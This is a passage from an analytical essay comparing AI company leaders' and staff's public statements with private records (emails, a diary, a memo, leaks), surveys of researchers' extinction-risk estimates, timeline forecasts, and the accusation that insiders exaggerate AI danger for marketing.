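The Senate testimony of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a clearer example of softened phrasing. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". At the hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read him that line and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs in reply. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, then told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman replied that his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

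Altman's answers to the senators made him sound much less worried than his blog suggests, though nothing he told them was false and anyone could read the blog. Coxon later accused executives of doing this, and in this case outsiders can see it without relying on a former colleague's memory.

### OpenAI's early emails

The fullest private records come from OpenAI, largely because of its legal dispute with Elon Musk. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018, and first sued it in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning its original mission. Both sides have since released many messages from the company's first years.

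The best-known email is from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then OpenAI's research director. On 2 January 2016 he wrote to Musk, copying Altman and Greg Brockman, about an article that criticised their plan to publish their research. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the technology, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

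Three weeks earlier, Sutskever and Brockman had announced OpenAI. They wrote that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with everyone. They did not mention that they might publish less later, or that openness would help them hire.

The announcement was true at the time, and Sutskever's email doesn't contradict it. OpenAI published a great deal in its early years. But a researcher who joined because of its openness would probably have wanted to know that one of its founders expected the openness to be temporary. OpenAI first acknowledged this publicly in April 2018, when it wrote in its charter that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing.

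In March 2023, after OpenAI had withheld most technical details of its GPT-4 model, Sutskever told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake. "We were wrong," he said. The email complicates this explanation because it shows that seven years earlier he had privately expected the change he now presented as a lesson learned. He may still have changed his mind about the timing.

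Public and private statements differ less on the danger of AI. In May 2015 Altman wrote privately to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should therefore build it first. His blog warning about the greatest threat to humanity, published three months earlier, was at least as stark as anything in the email. The email added his strategy, including his wish to beat Google. OpenAI's launch announcement that December was milder than the blog, and stated only that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly".

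### Brockman's diary

Musk's lawyers also obtained Brockman's personal diary, and the court unsealed parts of it in January 2026. The entries that drew the most attention are from 2017, when OpenAI's founders were arguing about whether to turn it into a for-profit company and who would control it. Publicly, OpenAI was still a nonprofit research organisation, and it announced a profit-making arm only in March 2019.

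In the diary, Brockman considered what he and Sutskever could honestly tell Musk. He wrote that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit but were turning it into a type of for-profit company three months later, "it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. In another entry, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

Musk's side treated the entries as proof that OpenAI's leaders had deceived him. OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted the entries selectively. It said he had himself agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm, had wanted control of it, and had left when the others refused. It argued that the entry about stealing the nonprofit concerned a plan to vote Musk off the board, which its leaders never carried out.

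A diary has no audience to please, so it comes close to the secret ballot that Kuran used to define a private preference. But people use diaries to try out thoughts they later reject. Brockman's entries show that he seriously wanted a for-profit company in 2017 and worried about being dishonest, but not that he had settled on a plan and was hiding it. They also contain much more about money, control and Musk than most people would expect from the public statements of a nonprofit founded to benefit humanity.

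### Sutskever's memo

In October 2025, Sutskever gave a deposition in the same lawsuit about the five days in November 2023 in which OpenAI's board, of which he was a member, dismissed Altman and then took him back. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors. In its opening lines he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, and he did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

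The board disclosed almost none of this at the time, saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later, with most of the staff threatening to leave, Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident it would build artificial general intelligence that was "both safe and beneficial" under the leadership of Altman and others.

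Sutskever may have changed his mind between the memo and the farewell. He testified that much of his evidence had come from another executive, Mira Murati, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. But he had an obvious reason to be polite, and the farewell came only days before the public learned of OpenAI's exit agreements. Outsiders could not have learned from the farewell that he had recently considered Altman unfit to run the company.

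Jan Leike also left that week, but he criticized the company. He and Sutskever had led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, and in July 2023 they had announced that 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured would go to the problem over four years. When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as paddo recalls. He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

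Leike's account suggests that a researcher can disagree with an employer's strategy for months while the public knows only of a hopeful announcement. Outsiders can also infer little from the tone of a single farewell post. Sutskever and Leike had run the same team and left within days of each other, but anyone who read only Sutskever's post would have formed the opposite impression of OpenAI from the one Leike's gave.

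### What lawsuits and leaks select

The records from Musk's lawsuit mostly concern promises, money and control, because lawyers search for documents that help them win. Extinction comes up mainly where it explains why the founders wanted to build AI. If Brockman or Sutskever wrote privately in 2017 about how likely they thought a catastrophe was, neither side had much reason to quote it, so the scarcity of such passages is not evidence that leaders were privately calm.

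Each side also chooses which passages to publicise. OpenAI itself released Sutskever's email in March 2024, to show that Musk had accepted a less open company. Musk's lawyers preferred the most damaging lines of the diary. Neither had a reason to publicise the many messages in which people presumably wrote the same thing in private as in public. The famous excerpts therefore make leaders look more two-faced than a random sample of their emails would.

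Leaks are selective too. In July 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted this would probably enrich dictators and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". In public he had argued that democracies needed to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. The message is franker than a press release, but Amodei wrote it to persuade his employees and must have known one of them might leak it. It shows how he wanted staff to understand the decision, which may differ from how he made it.

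These records come from founders and chief executives, who decide the company's strategy, own much larger stakes than ordinary researchers, and always speak for the company. They also have more to hide about its plans, and they help set the rules on speech that researchers have to follow. An engineer who trains models may know nothing about an argument over corporate structure and have taken no public position that a private record could contradict. Brockman's diary therefore does not show that researchers at OpenAI were concealing doubts of their own.

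The records still matter to researchers, because staff also rely on what their leaders tell them. A new OpenAI employee in 2016 could have sincerely told friends that the organisation would share its science with the world. The employee's public and private views would have matched, but an outsider would have learned nothing about what Sutskever expected.

Future records may reveal less, because executives who have seen a diary and private emails quoted in court have good reason to write less down, talk in person or send disappearing messages, as Sutskever did with his memo.

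## Surveys, timeline forecasts and the charge of exaggeration

Lawsuits and leaks mostly expose the private views of company leaders. Surveys can reach ordinary researchers, put the same question to all of them and keep their names secret. Several large surveys have covered AI researchers in general, but none has yet reliably measured what AI company staff think.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that asks people who publish at major machine-learning conferences for forecasts. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The median was 10% when AI Impacts asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Fortune cited the 10% figure after Hubinger gave a similar one. AI Impacts received 738 replies, from about 17% of the researchers it contacted.

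The two medians are inconsistent, because extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. AI Impacts put the questions to different people, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that mentioning a specific danger raises people's estimates.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 and heard from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those it reached. One question was about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question before the event started,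 though people who choose to attend such an event are clearly not typical.

Wording had an even larger effect on timelines. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. But they put the date by which machines could fully automate every occupation at 2116, although the two achievements sound almost the same.

Critics also questioned who answers the surveys and how much thought they give to their answers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell ignored her invitation, and told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were probably more likely to respond. Another computer scientist, Thomas Dietterich, doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully. His objection also applies to AI company staff who post their own estimates of the risk. Inside an AI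 company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) objected that AI Impacts treated researchers as forecasters and mentioned extinction in its question. In mid-2024 they asked instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of those who answered named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. The team had emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, of whom 7.6% started the survey, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited.

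These results are compatible with those of AI Impacts, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. So one can't infer how many researchers take extinction seriously from the 3% figure, or how much they worry about it from the 5% median.

Estimates also depend on the severity of the event. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI experts how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 70%. A headline about experts expecting an "AI catastrophe" could refer to the 62% estimate or to the 5% one.

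Opinions may also have changed since the older surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the London survey two years earlier, only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The two questions differ, so these results don't measure a change in opinion. A researcher can expect large benefits from AI and still want slower development.

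### Industry and university researchers

If AI companies frightened their staff into silence about extinction, an anonymous survey might find more worry in industry than public statements suggest. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports that the London team's 3% figure was about the same in industry and universities. But "industry" here covers any business whose employees publish AI research, and few of those businesses build the most capable models.

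Researchers in firms were also more likely than those in universities to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). More of them agreed that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

The closest thing to an anonymous study of AI company staff is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven of them worked at leading AI companies, and four had done so before. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

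All the participants at AI companies said that colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself and were encouraged to do so. One was impressed that leaders raised worries about it themselves and talked about them openly. This suggests that staff at these companies don't have to hide such fears from each other, though it doesn't show that they can repeat them to a journalist.

University researchers described pressure in the opposite direction. One participant said academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned a fear of losing funding. Academics may therefore understate their worries, and company staff may overstate theirs, so a gap between industry and academic opinion doesn't show which group is being honest. Company staff also attributed the gap to their first-hand experience of fast progress, and to believers leaving universities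 for the companies.

These interviews can't show how common any opinion is, because only 25 of 182 invited researchers took part and some came through the interviewers' own contacts. The interviewers removed names and let participants check their quotes, but each participant still had to trust the interviewer on the video call.

### What staff have said anonymously

Journalists and charities have gathered much anonymous testimony from AI company staff. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government. A co-author of that report said the level of concern among workers was "difficult to overstate". AIWI (2026) counted 16 cases in one year in which insiders took safety concerns to journalists anonymously. These cases show that some staff want anonymity, but not how many share their concerns.

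AIWI has also been running an anonymous survey for staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. The questions cover what concerns staff might raise, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they know about. Respondents need not name their employer. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the design. To keep out impostors, the organisers ask about small details only an insider would know.

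The organisers promise "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but say in their answers to common questions that they monitor metadata on how people complete the survey. This may be harmless, but an employee who fears dismissal will probably notice the contradiction and might still hesitate to take part. AIWI does not appear to have published any results. There seems to be no published survey of AI company staff on either catastrophic risk or their freedom to speak that has credible anonymity and a known response rate.

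### How a list experiment would work

A list experiment would protect staff even if they didn't trust the organisers, because nobody has to answer the sensitive question directly. Suppose 400 employees of one company are split at random into two groups of 200. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work" and "I spoke at a conference this year". The second group sees the same four and a fifth: "I have kept quiet about AI risk because I feared for my job." Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them.

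If the first group averages 1.9 true statements and the second 2.2, the fifth statement accounts for the extra 0.3, so an estimated 30% of staff have kept quiet out of fear. An employee who answers "2" does not reveal which two statements are true. If only 15% of staff admit to keeping quiet when asked directly in a normal anonymous survey, about half of those who kept quiet are hiding it even there.

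The method is imprecise, because the harmless statements add random variation. If the answers have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error in this example is about 20 percentage points, so the true share could be from 10% to 50%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 6,100 participants. Anthropic has only about 5,400 staff, judging by Andrew Trask's estimate of the share who signed the July petition, so researchers would have to survey staff from several companies together.

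The designers must also choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person, because anyone who answers "5" has admitted to the sensitive one. The experiment can't correct for staff who ignore the invitation, but it could test for distortion in either direction. A second version might use the statement "In public I sound more worried about AI than I am."

### Staff timelines and company timelines

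Companies announce timelines more readily than probabilities of disaster. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has repeatedly said that "powerful AI", which he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025). In October 2025 Sam Altman set OpenAI the goals of building an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said superintelligence was "in sight", Gizmodo reported, but he gave no date.

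Some staff forecasts from about the same time roughly matched these. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every four months and might reach 40 hours of human work after another five doublings, which implies a date around spring 2027. In a comment on the July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier*, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the leading companies were "very close" to AI that beats the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Zhao's claim is stronger than Zuckerberg's "in sight", but it came a year later.

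Others had different timelines from their employers. The OpenAI employee on LessWrong who called the danger "tiny" over the next few decades had much longer timelines than Altman's goals suggest. Coxon thought AI could be out of control by the end of 2027, before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, though he said so only after resigning.

In these few examples, staff do not consistently predict faster or slower progress than their companies do. The comparison is also loose, since a company's goal is partly meant to motivate people, and staff rarely define what they are predicting. Even close agreement would be hard to interpret, because staff and executives see the same unreleased models, and people who expect fast progress are more likely to take the job. Some staff may also repeat the official date because it is the easiest to defend at work.

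Company leaders predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of outside experts expected it later, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The institute also asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which Wladawsky-Berger misreads as the chance that the average expert gave to rapid progress by 2030. A panellist who was certain of rapid progress but expected many colleagues to deny it could have answered 23%.

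### Forecasts whose date has passed

Few staff attach a date and a clear test to a forecast, so there is little to score.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong for the software industry as a whole |
| Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, September 2025: models will work alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | About right for software tasks |
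| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated AI research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI said it had met the goal |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |

Amodei later said that his forecast had come true for much of the code written at Anthropic. If so, his mistake was to assume that the rest of the world would adopt a tool as quickly as the people who build it, which is easy for an insider to do. Schrittwieser extended a trend in METR's tests of AI models. By that measure, the leading models passed a task length of eight hours in early 2026, though METR only requires a model to succeed half the time at a given length.

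OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal of creating an AI research intern, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. This was on schedule, but OpenAI set the goal and judged the result itself, and "intern" has no agreed meaning.

Some outsiders erred much further on the side of caution. In 2025 the more sceptical quarter of the institute's experts gave about a 30% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Axios reported that an OpenAI model had produced a proof for one of them by September 2026. One event can't settle who forecasts better, but it is a reason not to dismiss short timelines merely because they come from people with something to sell.

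### The charge that insiders exaggerate

Critics say that talk of enormous power and danger makes an AI company's product sound impressive, raises the company's value and attracts recruits who want to work on something historic. Because Anthropic was weeks from its stock market listing, many people treated Hubinger's post about extinction as either a blunder or what Axios called "fear marketing". *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argued that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives get rich. Sceptics among the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues said AI companies had a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors, whereas academics answer to reviewers.

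The best evidence of exaggeration comes from posts about what AI can do. In January 2025 Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he missed doing research back when nobody there knew how to create superintelligence. Later that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the hype on Twitter was out of control and told people to cut their expectations a hundredfold. He said OpenAI had not built artificial general intelligence and would not release it the following month. But he had helped to create those expectations by posting, weeks earlier, that the world was near "the singularity", the point at which AI progress becomes too fast to follow.

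That October Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, deleted a post crediting GPT-5 with solving ten open mathematical problems, because the model had only found solutions that others had already published. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. Weil seems to have misunderstood the result rather than invented it. People can exaggerate out of enthusiasm without meaning to deceive, especially when no one has to approve their posts.

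Companies' lobbying is further evidence on whether their leaders believe their own warnings about AI. The New York politician Alex Bores told his followers that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Leaders who believed their warnings might be expected to welcome audits, though they could also fear AI and still think a particular bill is bad. The researchers who give warnings also don't usually direct the lobbying.

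The replies are stronger for catastrophic risk than for timelines. Axios pointed out that leading AI scientists had been giving similar odds for years. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". The shares he gave up are better evidence than this denial, because a marketer would also deny it.

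Even Newport, a harsh critic of the companies, doubted the marketing explanation. He argued in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the danger comes from a narrow type of system, AI agents that run for days without supervision and have hacking tools and few safety checks. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue. He guessed that they continued because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence, which would make their staff sincere but, in his view, mistaken. The claim about revenue is doubtful, however, since companies hope to sell agents that can do long tasks without help.

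Alarm also has commercial costs. Newport supported a call to boycott both companies' consumer products. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Staff warnings are only one cause, since people also worry about jobs and electricity bills. But a company that wanted to build data centres and avoid regulation would take a large risk by frightening people on purpose.

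The public also hears an unrepresentative selection of what staff write. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, while Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that the difference came mostly from timing, because the public had turned against data centres by the time Coxon posted. He also mentions an "availability cascade", Kuran and Sunstein's term for a claim that seems more plausible each time people repeat it, whether or not it is true. Coxon's larger audience is therefore no evidence that he was more accurate than Leike, or that more of his colleagues agreed with him.

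### Lehane's request for restraint

In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked for less alarm about AI. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He wanted the industry to do a much better job of explaining why AI would be good for people and their families (Angelo 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*).

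Lehane criticised both the "doomers" and utopian predictions of a life spent painting at the beach, so he was asking for moderation, though he also wanted more emphasis on the benefits. He had a serious reason, because a man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home the week before, and the authorities found a manifesto in which the man warned of human extinction. There was also a commercial reason, as only 26% of American voters had a positive view of AI in a recent NBC News poll and 46% had a negative one.

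He complained that people had predicted extreme things that "haven't come to fruition". Angelo's examples are forecasts about jobs. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had predicted that most office tasks would be automated within 12 to 18 months. A survey of 6,000 executives had found little effect from AI so far, but neither forecast was yet due.

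Lehane was addressing the whole industry, and nothing suggests that he ordered OpenAI's researchers to change what they posted. But staff could easily take the remark as guidance, particularly economists, because the head of economic research reportedly answered to the company's global affairs chief.

If it was guidance, senior staff did not follow it for long. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed "for much longer". Three days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra as a major step towards artificial general intelligence. Pachocki was arguing against building Astra's successors as fast as possible, which would be an odd way to promote the model, though a cynic could read his warning as part of the launch.

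### Which statements help the company

The marketing charge is most plausible for timelines. Investors will pay more for a company that expects to automate most office work in three years than for one that expects to take thirty, and ambitious researchers would rather join it. A short timeline can also hurt the company if it frightens workers or turns out to be wrong, but the benefits come sooner. Readers have more reason to suspect exaggeration when a researcher says that a great advance is close than when the same researcher says it has been delayed.

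Warnings of catastrophe can advertise a company's product, but they also encourage boycotts, lawsuits and regulation, so companies may want different amounts of alarm at different times. Altman urged senators in 2023 to require licences for advanced AI, but by 2025 he had adopted a more optimistic tone and told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). Later in 2025 he set the goal of an automated researcher by March 2028. His timelines were as ambitious as ever even though his public tone on risk had softened, so a company can evidently promise fast progress without talking about extinction.

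Criticism of an employer's strategy has the least commercial value. A researcher who writes that the company should stop training larger models, or that its safety plan won't work, gives customers and investors a reason to leave, so a wish to promote the company's product cannot explain the statement. Staff have more reason to understate such criticism than to exaggerate it.
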